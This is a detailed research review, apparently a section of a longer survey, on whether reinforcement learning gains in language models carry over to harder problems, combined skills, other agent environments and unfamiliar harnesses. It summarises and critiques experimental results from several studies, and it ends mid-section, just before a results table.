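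A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each test. Its gains often carried over to harder problems of the same kind, but the extent varied by subject. In logic puzzles, the model gained 61 points at the difficulty it had practised and 53 at a higher one. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On the hardest common-factor problems, accuracy stayed at 3% even after training on all four easier levels.

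Compositional generalization was much weaker. After training, the model often solved more than 69% of the problems that needed a single skill, but scores on problems that combined two skills mostly rose by 6 points or less. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a similar one reduced the benefit. On transformative problems, the model usually scored near zero before and after training. In one case, practice at finding the rank of a matrix raised scores on ordinary problems by 56 points but lowered them from 70% to about 40% on problems that needed another approach.

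In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the model in OMEGA failed to combine skills because it never had to do so in training. They invented 25 functions with meaningless names, each of which changes a string of letters. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another puts brackets around each letter. Applying these two to "aab" in that order gives «a»«b», but the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b». They first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model all the functions one at a time. They then used reinforcement learning on some of the functions and tested the model on combinations of the others, without showing it any definitions.

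Training on single functions brought the model to about 90% accuracy on single functions, but it solved almost no problems that combined three. Training on pairs raised its accuracy on unseen combinations of three functions from about 5% to 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. The model did more than get better at selecting among answers it could already produce, since its lead over its starting model on combinations of five grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Before training, it ignored the combination in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. Afterwards it never did, and most of its errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

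The training method also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers to the same pairs, it never scored above 2.6% on combinations of three.

The most relevant result for transfer involves Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers into an expression that equals a target. Yuan and colleagues taught some models the basics of Countdown by supervised training, but none of the models practised it in reinforcement learning. A model that knew the basics solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. This rose to 20% after reinforcement learning on single string functions, and to 35% after reinforcement learning that included pairs of functions. A model that had practised pairs of functions but had not learned the basics failed completely.

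Combining steps therefore seems to be a general skill, which fits the habits account, but it helps only where the model already knows the steps. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is why, in Guru, training in other domains helped mainly with subjects that pretraining had covered well.

Researchers disagree about how much preparation a model needs before it can learn to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems worked only if earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Without them, the model did not improve, even though it could solve each part. The longer chains may have given it too few successes to learn from. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their Llama model sometimes solved, and that model had probably seen nested functions in ordinary code.

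Similar training also works on less artificial problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the other. Practising these pairs instead of single problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter one. But some combinations remain hard. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on Countdown learned to handle more numbers and new forms of expression but stayed unreliable on some deeply nested expressions.

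*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. An agent that has practised searching a database and updating a calendar separately may still fail when the search result determines what to put in the calendar. For agents, this favours environments with long tasks over those that train single actions.

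### Habits of reasoning and the length of training

Some of the clearest evidence for the habits account comes from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues found that longer imitation training on mathematics eventually helped with other subjects. They also trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to Countdown, which contain a lot of trial, error and checking but only simple arithmetic. The table gives percentage scores.

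| Training material | AIME 2024 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, final solutions only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Countdown, with full reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on Countdown, a number game, improved programming and graduate-level science more than training on varied mathematics problems did when the model saw only the final solutions. Countdown gave about a third of the programming improvement and almost half of the science improvement that full mathematical reasoning gave. The rest presumably depended on the content or difficulty of the mathematics, so habits explain only part of the transfer. A weaker 20-billion-parameter model gained less than one point on MATH-500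 from the same Countdown solutions, while the 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.7 points.

Scores outside mathematics first fell and then recovered, and Ren and colleagues' records of the model's answers suggest why. Early in training, the model's answers became very long, and it kept exploring unproductive paths. Later its answers became shorter, and the correct ones contained more checking. The model seems to have copied the length of the reasoning before it learned to use the methods. The pattern also appeared when the researchers trained on programming solutions, and in models from other developers, though less clearly in one of Google's Gemma models. Training too aggressively made scores fall again.

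Ren and colleagues showed this fall and recovery only for supervised training. There is less reason to expect it in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts and has no unfamiliar style to pick up. The run that Yue and colleagues followed had no early fall, and most of its gain on new problems came in the first third of training. The Guru team reported no recovery after the collapse in simple programming scores. Short reinforcement learning runs may still understate transfer, because the model may need a long time to start solving problems it failed at first.

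## Whether training in one agent environment helps in another

In most of the experiments on mathematics, code and puzzles, the model reads a question and writes one answer. An agent has to act over many turns, choosing from a set of actions and using each response to decide what to do next. Habits such as checking results may carry over from one environment to another, but the model has to apply them through unfamiliar actions and feedback. To measure how much carries over, Xi and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five text environments, then tested them in all five.

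### The five environments

| Environment | Example of a task | Actions | Scoring | Turn limit in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop (WebShop) | Buy a product that fits a description | Search, click | Partial credit | 10 |
| Search quiz (SearchQA) | Answer a factual question | Search, answer | All or nothing | 5 |
| Crafting game (TextCraft) | Make a Minecraft item from its ingredients | Get, craft, check inventory | All or nothing | 15 |
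| Household (ALFWorld) | Heat an apple and put it in the bin | Go to, open, take, heat, clean and others | All or nothing | 30 |
| Grid world (BabyAI) | Go to the yellow ball | Turn, move, pick up, drop and others | Partial credit | 10 |

The environments also differ in what a model has to know and read, and in how much they help it choose valid actions. The shop and the search quiz require world knowledge and return long pages of results, while the other three describe a small scene or a set of recipes. Only the grid world lists the valid actions at every turn. The household responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", without indicating what went wrong.

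### Gains in trained and untrained environments

The table shows each model's starting scores and the change in points after training. Bold figures are for the environment used in training.

| Model and training | Shop | Search quiz | Crafting | Household | Grid world | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, starting score | 15.3 | 23.7 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 61.8 | |
| 3B, shop | **+72.6** | +2.2 | +4.0 | +9.9 | +9.1 | +6.3 |
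| 3B, search quiz | +7.7 | **+18.1** | +8.3 | −1.1 | +3.9 | +4.7 |
| 3B, crafting | −0.8 | −1.5 | **+59.4** | −2.2 | +1.9 | −0.7 |
| 3B, household | +6.6 | −0.2 | +10.4 | **+78.6** | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 3B, grid world | +13.1 | −1.0 | +2.3 | −8.7 | **+24.7** | +1.4 |
| 7B, starting score | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| 7B, shop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.7 |
| 7B, search quiz | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
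| 7B, crafting | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| 7B, household | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| 7B, grid world | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** | −3.2 |

For the 3B model, the transfer ratio comes from these averages:

held-in gain = (72.6 + 18.1 + 59.4 + 78.6 + 24.7) / 5 = 50.7

held-out gain = (6.3 + 4.7 − 0.7 + 4.9 + 1.4) / 5 = 3.3

transfer ratio = 3.3 / 50.7 = 0.07

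For the 7B model, the ratio is 0.08. Training in one environment therefore produced about a twelfth to a fifteenth of the improvement that training in the target environment would have.

These averages combine very different results. The 7B model improved in 15 of the 20 held-out tests, but more than 60% of its total held-out gain came from the grid world, where it improved after training in any of the other four environments. In both the search quiz and the household, each model's average held-out change was slightly negative. The 7B model had the largest drop, in the shop after training in the grid world, but the same training raised the 3B model's shop score from 15.3 to 28.4. A later version of the paper, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, describes transfer to unseen environments as "unstable", which fits the table better than the earlier version's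 "weaker".

Even the small average gain may overstate how much skill carried over. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained a 7B model to predict what would happen next in a household environment, but rewarded it by coin flip. Its success rate on household tasks still rose from 11.5% to 30.4%, and far fewer of its actions failed. A gain of a few points can therefore come from the training process even when the rewards carry no useful information. Xi and colleagues did not run a control of this kind.

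A second group found even less transfer with a larger model. In *AgentRL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of a 14-billion-parameter model in five environments: the household, the shop, a database, a knowledge graph and a computer's operating system. From their scores, the average gain is 40.0 points in the environment each copy trained in and 1.3 points in the others, a ratio of 0.03. Transfer again depended heavily on the target environment. All four models trained elsewhere improved on operating-system tasks, and three of them scored slightly higher than the model trained on those tasks. But all four models trained outside the knowledge graph got worse at it, and the success rates of those trained outside the household fell there from 8.7% to between 0% and 5.7%.

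Transfer also depended on the pair of environments in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a study of negotiation and scheduling by Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026). They trained a 4B model in each of six environments and found that training on one game improved performance on others with a similar structure, while training on games unlike the rest did not help elsewhere. *Gym-V* (2026) reports sparse and fragile transfer among four multi-turn visual games, with training on one game sometimes lowering performance on another.

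### From easy tasks to hard ones

Gains carry over far more within an environment than between environments. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. Training the model only on easy tasks raised its scores on hard tasks by an average of 39.7 points, compared with 45.0 points from training on the hard tasks themselves. Training on easy tasks therefore gave 88% of the improvement from direct training, while training in another environment gave 8%.

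The 3B model got 94% of the benefit in the same comparison. In the crafting game, it scored higher on hard tasks after training on easy ones (49.4) than after training on hard ones (42.2), perhaps because it rarely solved a hard task at first and so had few successes to learn from. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones usually worked best. The 7B model scored 64.0 on the hard crafting tasks this way, compared with 52.3 when it trained on both kinds together.

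Once a model has learned how an environment works, it can evidently use that knowledge on tasks well beyond those it practised. Developers therefore need not make the tasks in a new environment as hard as the work the model will eventually do.

### Training in several environments

A developer who needs a model to work in several environments can train it in one after another, if each round doesn't erase what the model learned before. Xi and colleagues tested this with the 7B model on all 20 ordered pairs of their environments. The second round of training lowered the score in the first environment by only 2.0 points on average. The score fell most in the crafting game, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on the search quiz.

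Training in one environment first did not generally raise the model's final score in a second. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the model scored lower than a specialist trained only in the second environment, and across all 20 it averaged 2.3 points lower. After training in the household and then the grid world, it scored 75.6 in the grid world, 13 points below the specialist. Xi and colleagues write that models trained in sequence match or exceed the specialists, but this is true of only some pairs, such as the shop followed by the crafting game, where the model scored 82.5 and the specialist 80.9. These are final scores, so the earlier training may still have made the second environment quicker to learn.

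Training in a second environment also added little in the remaining three. Held-out gains averaged 3.8 points after two environments and 3.4 after one, and individual results were hard to predict. Training in the household and then on the search quiz raised the model's score in the shop from 28.6 to 53.0. Training in the household and then in the shop lowered its score in the grid world from 67.0 to 49.7, even though training in either one alone had raised it. Order also mattered, as the model scored 15.6 points higher on the crafting game after training in the grid world and then on the search quiz than after the reverse.

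Sequential training worked better in an independent experiment with two of the same environments. In *TSRL*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained a 7B model in the household, after which it completed only 2.8% of shop tasks. Training in the shop then raised this to 70.0%, above the 64.3% of a model trained only there, while its success rate in the household barely changed (74.4% to 74.2%). A model trained in the reverse order also beat one trained only in the household, by 3.6 points. The models trained in sequence had more training in total, so their advantage may not come from the other environment in particular.

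Imitation caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. When Fu and colleagues trained the shop model on expert demonstrations from the household, its success rate in the shop fell from 64.3% to 29.4%. Reinforcement learning in the household left it at 65.0%. This fits the evidence from mathematics that a model changes less when it learns from its own attempts.

The alternative is to mix all the environments in one training run. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a single 14B model in their five environments and reached an average score of 67.7, nearly matching the 67.8 from choosing the best of the five specialists for each environment. They rescaled the advantages separately for each environment so that one with larger or more variable scores would not dominate the updates, and performance dropped without this step. Xi and colleagues found that training in their five environments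 in sequence worked about as well as mixing them, though the model forgot more of the household tasks and the search quiz in long sequences.

Hua and colleagues used their transfer results to choose the order in which to train a model on their six negotiation and scheduling environments. The resulting 4B model averaged 0.627, about the same as GPT-4.1's 0.625. For a much larger model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that training in 21 environments at once produced stable gains, while training in only one caused severe losses on other benchmarks.

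Mixing therefore stops environments from interfering with each other, but the good results still come from environments in the mixture. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on their five environments, its average score in them rose by 33.2 points. On a separate test of calling software functions, its score rose by 1.5 points, from 59.9 to 61.4.

### Prior knowledge and interfaces

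Xi and colleagues attribute the uneven transfer to differences in the environments' interfaces and the knowledge they require. They argue that transfer to the crafting game and the grid world is easy because these demand little background knowledge, while transfer to the household and the search quiz is hard because these reject any action that is not exactly right and reward only complete success.

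Examples from their logs make part of this convincing. In the shop, the untrained model pasted the whole instruction into the search bar and got many irrelevant products. After training on the search quiz, it searched for the key details and picked the right item, so a skill learned in one environment helped directly in the other. The model trained in the household had not practiced searching, and in the search quiz it kept repeating nearly the same search and giving the same answer.

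The five features that Xi and colleagues list do not fully explain the pattern, however. By their classification, the household and the crafting game match on all five: both check actions strictly, reward only success, provide no list of valid actions, need no world knowledge and return unstructured text. Yet the 7B model's average held-out change was +4.2 points in the crafting game and −1.4 in the household.

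Changing the interface alone can hurt an agent's performance. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, found that changes such as renaming an action or altering the notation, without changing the underlying task, cut a trained agent's accuracy at calling functions by nearly 25%. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) reports that agents trained by imitation in the shop environment kept trying to "click" after the researchers renamed that action "press", even when the environment listed the valid actions.

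### A test of the action-list explanation

Xi and colleagues propose a more specific cause for the 7B model's collapse in the shop after training in the grid world. The grid world lists the valid actions at every turn, and they argue that the model came to depend on this list. If so, developers could avoid the problem by removing the list during training, without building more environments.

Some of their results are hard to reconcile with this. The 3B model trained with the same list, yet it improved by 13.1 points in the shop, which has no list. The 7B model also improved slightly in the crafting game and the household, which have no lists either.

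In 2026, two students in a reinforcement learning course at Stanford tested the explanation directly. They trained the 3B model in the grid world twice, once with the list at every turn and once with only a few fixed examples of how to write an action. The average score in the grid world rose from 0.273 to 0.321 with the list and to 0.323 without it. In the household, both trained models succeeded in 1.3% of games, the same as the untrained model.

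The students then changed the interface at test time. When they removed the list from the grid world, both trained models still scored at least 0.273, compared with 0.188 for the untrained model, so neither depended on it. Adding a similar list to the household environment did not help the trained models. The students concluded that the list did not cause the poor transfer.

The experiment isolates the effect of the list well, but it is coursework with only one full training run for each version, so it cannot settle the matter. The models gained only about 5 points in the grid world, against 24.7 for the 3B model of Xi and colleagues, so they may have trained too little to become dependent on the list. A success rate of 1.3% is one win in 80 household games, so it could hardly fall any further. Che and colleagues found that an untrained 7B model succeeded in 11.5% of household attempts with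 a list of valid actions and 0.02% without one. The students' 3B model gained nothing from a list, which suggests that it was too weak for this test to show much. The students also did not test the 7B model in the shop, which is the case the explanation was meant to cover.

Their own explanation is that the model learned in the grid world to head for the nearest plausible object and act on it, which is usually enough there. The household requires a longer search and several steps in the right order. In one game, the model had to heat an apple. It went to the fridge, found no apple, picked up a potato instead and spent the rest of the game trying to heat and cool it. If this habit is the cause, removing the list would not help, and the model would need practice on tasks with a different structure. The evidence for this explanation comes from reading individual games, but the 3B model of Xi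 and colleagues also did worse in the household after training in the grid world, falling from 13.2 to 4.5.

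## Which features of an environment and its interface help lessons carry over

Building a separate environment for every kind of work is an expensive way to widen coverage, the share of the tasks developers care about that resemble something in the training set. Developers could spend less if some environments teach more transferable lessons than others, or if varying the text and tools of an existing environment works about as well as building a new one.

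### Rich observations and long plans

Liu and colleagues, working at Meta, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. Two were the shop and the household that Xi and colleagues also used. The third was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target on a small grid. The fourth was a simulated science laboratory, where a task might be to test whether an unknown substance conducts electricity. Like the household, the laboratory involves walking between rooms and handling objects, but it has more actions and harder tasks.

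The original model almost never succeeded in the shop or the laboratory, so the researchers prepared two starting models. They gave one 20 steps of reinforcement learning in the shop. They gave the other a short mid-training stage on expert demonstrations from the laboratory, mixed with a model's own attempts in the household and the shop. Each training run then lasted 150 steps, and the researchers repeated it with three random seeds.

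They measured two features of each environment on 128 attempts by the mid-trained model. Observation richness is the average number of characters in the text describing the current state. Planning complexity is the average number of steps per attempt, with attempts limited to 50 steps and every failure counted as 50. The table shows both features and the mid-trained model's results.

| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Held-in gain | Average held-out change |
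|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| Shop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| Household | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Training in any of the four environments lowered this model's score in the other three. The losses were smallest after training in the laboratory and Sokoban, which have long observations and need long plans. They were larger after training in the shop, which has long observations but needs less planning, and in the household, which has short observations.

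The mid-trained model's success rate on laboratory tasks fell from 18.0% to 13.0% after training in Sokoban, and to 10.0% after training in the household instead, even though the household looks much more like a laboratory. Liu and colleagues conclude that realism and similar wording matter less than what an environment requires the model to do. In Sokoban, the model has to find the relevant coordinates in a long list and plan several moves ahead, because a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Laboratory tasks also require this kind of searching and planning. In the household, the model can do well with shortcuts that work only there.

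The comparison is weaker than it looks. Training in the shop, where planning is easiest, left the laboratory score at 13.8%, slightly higher than training in Sokoban did. The model had also learned much more in the household than in Sokoban, and learning more may cause more forgetting. Liu and colleagues checked this by training in Sokoban for 300 steps, which raised the held-in gain to 68.4 points. The average held-out loss was then 4.7 points, still smaller than the household's 6.7, but the laboratory score fell to 9.7%, no better than after household training. The transfer ratios at 150 steps also differ little, at about −0.11 for the laboratory and the household, −0.10 for Sokoban and −0.16 for the shop.

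The two measures are also rough. In Liu and colleagues' example of a Sokoban state, much of the text is the game's rules and wall positions. The planning measure depends heavily on how often the model fails, since an environment where the model succeeds 20% of the time scores at least 40 steps, however short the successful attempts are.

The result for planning is only a correlation across four environments. Four environments can be ranked in 24 ways, so an irrelevant feature has a 1 in 24 chance of producing the observed order. Researchers can think of many features, so one could match by chance. Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

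Gains can carry over between environments where the interaction works in similar ways. Two of the six environments in the negotiation study by Hua and colleagues involve haggling over prices. Training in the first raised the score in the second from 0.174 to 0.491, and training in the second raised the score in the first from 0.318 to 0.502. These were the two largest transfer effects in the study. The household and the laboratory share rooms and objects, but their tasks require different procedures.

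### Adding irrelevant details

It is hard to make a task require more planning without changing the task itself, but easy to lengthen the observations. Liu and colleagues therefore added irrelevant text during training, much as roboticists vary friction and lighting in domain randomization. In the household environment, the model might read about a greasy mug near the sink that had nothing to do with its task. They added advertisements and unsuitable products to the shopping environment, and objects in places the player could not reach to Sokoban. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. Each attempt had a 50% chance of including the extra text, because too much of it made the tasks too hard to learn.

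The table compares average success rates in held-out environments. The averages for the model without mid-training leave out the laboratory, where that model hardly ever succeeded.

| Starting model | Training environment | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mid-training | Household | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Without mid-training | Shop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
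| Without mid-training | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| With mid-training | Household | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| With mid-training | Shop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| With mid-training | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

The added text improved all six averages, by 6% to 33%, and changed held-in gains by no more than 4 points. (The paper gives larger percentages for the first three rows than its success rates imply.) This is better evidence than the ranking of environments, because only the text changed. In most runs, however, the text recovered less than half of the held-out performance lost in training. Only one of the 15 individual held-out scores ended above the starting model's, so the method mainly limits the damage from training.

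It is also unclear whether longer observations help because they are richer. If short observations were the problem, the household environment should have benefited most from longer ones. Instead, it improved the least or nearly the least for both starting models, while the shop and Sokoban improved even though their observations were already long. Perhaps the model learns to ignore irrelevant information, and longer text helps only by giving it more to ignore.

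*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes a training method that introduces imperfect instructions and unreliable tool results, and makes them harder to handle as the model improves. Agents trained this way did better both in noisy settings and on standard benchmarks without noise.

### Mid-training and step-by-step thinking

Mid-training helped preserve performance in the environments it covered. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, the model's shop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without mid-training, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. The mid-training data for the shop and the household were a model's own attempts, including failures, so some exposure to an environment may be enough to preserve what a model can do there.

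Mid-training had the opposite effect on Sokoban, which was missing from the mid-training data. Training in the shop barely changed the first model's Sokoban score (12.5% to 12.8%) but lowered the mid-trained model's score from 14.1% to 9.0%. Training in the household had a similar effect. Using mid-training to protect performance in some environments may therefore make performance in others more fragile, although this evidence comes from only one environment outside the mid-training data, and scores there were low.

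Liu and colleagues also trained and tested models that had to act without first writing out their reasoning. In the household, the model without mid-training learned slightly more this way, succeeding 77% of the time instead of 73%. But it scored only 0.8% in the shop, compared with 15.2% for the model that reasoned first. With mid-training, the shop scores were 1.0% without written reasoning and 30.5% with it.

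Removing the reasoning had a smaller effect in other cases. The paper's underlying scores imply that it lowered average held-out performance by 22% to 36% when the mid-trained model practised in the shop, Sokoban or the laboratory. The paper itself reports drops of over 200%, but a success rate can't fall by more than 100%. Scores in Sokoban sometimes rose. Liu and colleagues give the starting models' scores only with reasoning, so some of the drop may simply come from acting without reasoning in a difficult environment.

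MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025), an article about the Chinese company's M2 model, also recommends that agents reason throughout a task, not only at the start, so they can respond to unexpected tool results. The developers at first expected that training with more tools would be enough for the model to handle new ones. Benchmark scores rose, but performance collapsed when they changed the harness. They then also varied the instructions, user requests, files and tool results. They report good results with unfamiliar harnesses but give no figures.

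### Eighteen harnesses out of 243

In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested harness variation more systematically. They divided a harness into five components and had a language model write alternatives to each.

| Component | Original | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Plain rules | Rules within a product description | Rules within a story |
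| Tools | Ordinary names | Related names, plus useless tools | Meaningless names, plus useless tools |
| Tool results | Plain output | Output with server details | Output with tags giving run time and other data |
| Memory | Full history | Summary and last five turns | Summary in a file and last three turns |
| Workflow | Free | Plan first | Plan first and check every three steps |

Choosing one version of each component gives 3⁵ = 243 harnesses. Training on all of them would spread a fixed budget thinly, while a random selection might contain misleading patterns. If every harness with meaningless tool names also shortened the history, the model would never practise using such names with the full history. Bai and colleagues avoided such patterns with a balanced design, a method from experimental statistics.

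A smaller case shows how it works. With three components and two versions of each, there are eight possible harnesses, but four are enough to include every pair of versions:

| Harness | Tool names | Memory | Workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | Full | Free |
| B | Ordinary | Summary | Plan first |
| C | Meaningless | Full | Plan first |
| D | Meaningless | Summary | Free |

Any two columns contain each of the four possible pairs exactly once. The other four harnesses, such as one with meaningless names, a summary and a plan, consist of familiar parts in a new combination, so they can serve as a test. The general rule is

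number of harnesses = repetitions of each pair × (versions per component)²

which gives 1 × 2² = 4 here. With three versions, any two components have nine possible pairs, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of nine. Nine is too few for five components. A balanced design needs at least one harness plus two for each component (three versions allow two independent comparisons), or 1 + 5 × 2 = 11. The next multiple of nine is 18 = 2 × 3². Every version then appears in six harnesses, and every pair of versions in two.

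### Performance with new harnesses

Bai and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 13,500 tasks that involve working with files. One copy of each model trained only with the original harness. Another trained for the same number of steps with the 18 selected harnesses, usually with two similar harnesses per task. The researchers then tested the models on three benchmarks, using Claude Code, which none of the models had trained with, and 18 new combinations of the same harness components.

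| Model and algorithm | Before training | One harness | 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 21.9 | 29.8 | 39.0 |
| 4B, PPO | 21.9 | 33.9 | 36.9 |
| 30B, GRPO | 31.4 | 37.3 | 42.8 |
| 30B, PPO | 31.4 | 36.3 | 41.9 |

In the first row, varying the harness more than doubled the gain from training. Training with one harness even lowered scores in some tests. On JobBench-Easy, a benchmark of professional work, the 4B model with Claude Code scored 6.8 before training, 5.8 after GRPO training with one harness and 14.8 after training with 18. Someone who tested only the single-harness model on this benchmark would have concluded that no gains carried over to professional work.

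Training can tie a skill closely to its harness, as the larger model's results show. On the benchmark most like its training tasks, the 30B model trained with GRPO scored 59.8 with the one harness it had practised on and 48.1 with new combinations. The model trained on 18 harnesses scored 59.6 with the original harness and 58.6 with new combinations, which narrowed the gap from 11.7 points to 1.0.

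With Claude Code, however, the difference was much smaller, with the two models scoring 46.0 and 49.6. New combinations of practised components come from the same distribution as the training tasks, but Claude Code does not. Variation in training closes the gap in performance between the training tasks and those new combinations, as extra levels did in CoinRun.

The main comparison also used a relatively weak single harness, which inflates the advantage of the 18. Bai and colleagues trained the 4B model separately on three other single harnesses, and all three gave better results than the original. The best raised the overall average to 36.0, which reduces the advantage of the 18 harnesses from 9.2 points to about 3. When tested with Claude Code alone, the model scored 36.1 after training on the best single harness and 37.2 after training on the 18. That single harness includes useless tools,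 heavily shortened memory, and compulsory planning and checking. Much of the benefit attributed to variety in the main comparison may therefore come from practising under difficult conditions.

A few harnesses may also be enough. On the two benchmarks with reported results for this comparison, three harnesses that together included every version of every component gave about three quarters of the improvement with Claude Code that a balanced set of 18 gave. Using all 243 gave worse results than using the balanced 18. Over 300 steps of 16 tasks each, each harness came up about 20 times in the full set, compared with about 267 times in the set of 18. A random set of 18 also did worse than the balanced set, by 2.6 to 5 points. These scores average three rounds of testing, which does not account for differences between training runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

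### When varied harnesses did not help

In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from training an 8-billion-parameter model on attempts at programming tasks made with four harnesses. The model's average success rate with those four rose by less than one percentage point, and its success rate with a fifth did not improve significantly. The choice of harness mattered far more than the training, with average success rates ranging from 2.1% with one harness to 9.3% with another.

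They also compared two ways of calculating advantages. If every attempt at a task succeeds in one harness and fails in another, comparing attempts within each harness gives no training signal. Pooling attempts across harnesses does, but it may reward habits that suit only the easier harness. Neither method was consistently better on the unseen harness.

This experiment differs from Bai and colleagues' in ways that could explain the result. The model learned from a fixed set of stored attempts at 183 tasks instead of making new attempts as it improved, and it rarely solved a task. When training barely works with familiar harnesses, there is little improvement to carry over to new ones. Le and colleagues also did not train a model on a single harness for comparison, so they could not measure how much variety contributed.

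*Harness-S* (2026) describes a method that uses related harnesses to find solutions when the main harness fails, then trains the model to succeed with the main one. With Claude Code or OpenClaw as the harness, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed one trained on a fixed mixture of harnesses, but it still did worse than with its own harness.

### Variation in developers' training data

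Developers already use this kind of variation. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an open programming model trained on data that present tools in many formats. Adding formats while keeping the amount of data fixed raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified. *K2-Horizon* (2026) used nine combinations of formats for describing and calling tools during mid-training. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), developers built small harnesses with interchangeable parts, because the parts of commercial harnesses depend on one another too closely to vary one at a time.

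A test in the Qwen report measures only whether a model writes its tool calls in the form that a given programming application requires. GLM-4.7, a large open model of the time, scored 100% on one application's format and 0% on another's. An agent that can't write tool calls in the second application's format fails every task there, whatever it knows about programming.

### How much of the failure lies in the interface

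When the task stays the same, an unfamiliar interface can cause most of a failure to transfer. In *OpenForgeRL*, most of the gain from training disappeared when only the harness changed. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the 30B model dropped 11.7 points on new combinations, but only one point when training included varied harnesses, so nearly all of the original drop came from dependence on the training harness.

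The interface matters less when the tasks change too. Adding irrelevant text reduced performance losses in Liu and colleagues' held-out environments but almost never produced a gain. For Bai and colleagues' 30B model trained with GRPO, varying the harnesses added 10.5 points on new combinations when the tasks resembled those in training, but only 0.7 on the professional tasks of JobBench-Easy. With Claude Code, the gain on those professional tasks was 4.2 points.

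The transfer ratio of about 0.08 for Xi and colleagues' agents therefore probably understates how much skill carried over, since every test also changed the actions and the form of the feedback. None of these experiments shows how much higher the ratio would be with a familiar interface. Varying the harness takes little effort and lets an agent apply its existing skills in more places, but an agent that has never learned to reconcile accounts still needs tasks that teach it to do so.

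## Large models trained on one narrow collection of work tasks

Xi and colleagues trained agents with at most 7 billion parameters in text games and simplified websites. Three 2026 experiments trained much larger models on more realistic work, and all three found gains well outside the training tasks. Each used only 363 to 1,700 tasks. If training on so few tasks can improve performance on many kinds of work, developers may need far fewer environments than the small-model results suggest.

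All three experiments come from Surge AI, which sells training environments of this kind. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its data has broad effects, so each experiment's controls matter.

### From office work to software

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks in 27 categories. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and file management, often several at once. None was a software engineering task. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns. A program checked the resulting files against a list of criteria.

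The starting model rarely completed a task, so reinforcement learning would have had little to learn from. The researchers first trained it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts at the same tasks by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. They then ran one pass of reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per task. The reward was the fraction of criteria met, but *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same run, also describes a minimum reward for effort. An attempt that met none of the criteria could still earn 0.40 by making six tool calls, using more than three different tools and ending normally.

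The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with one attempt each. The τ²-Bench scores come from an earlier evaluation than the others.

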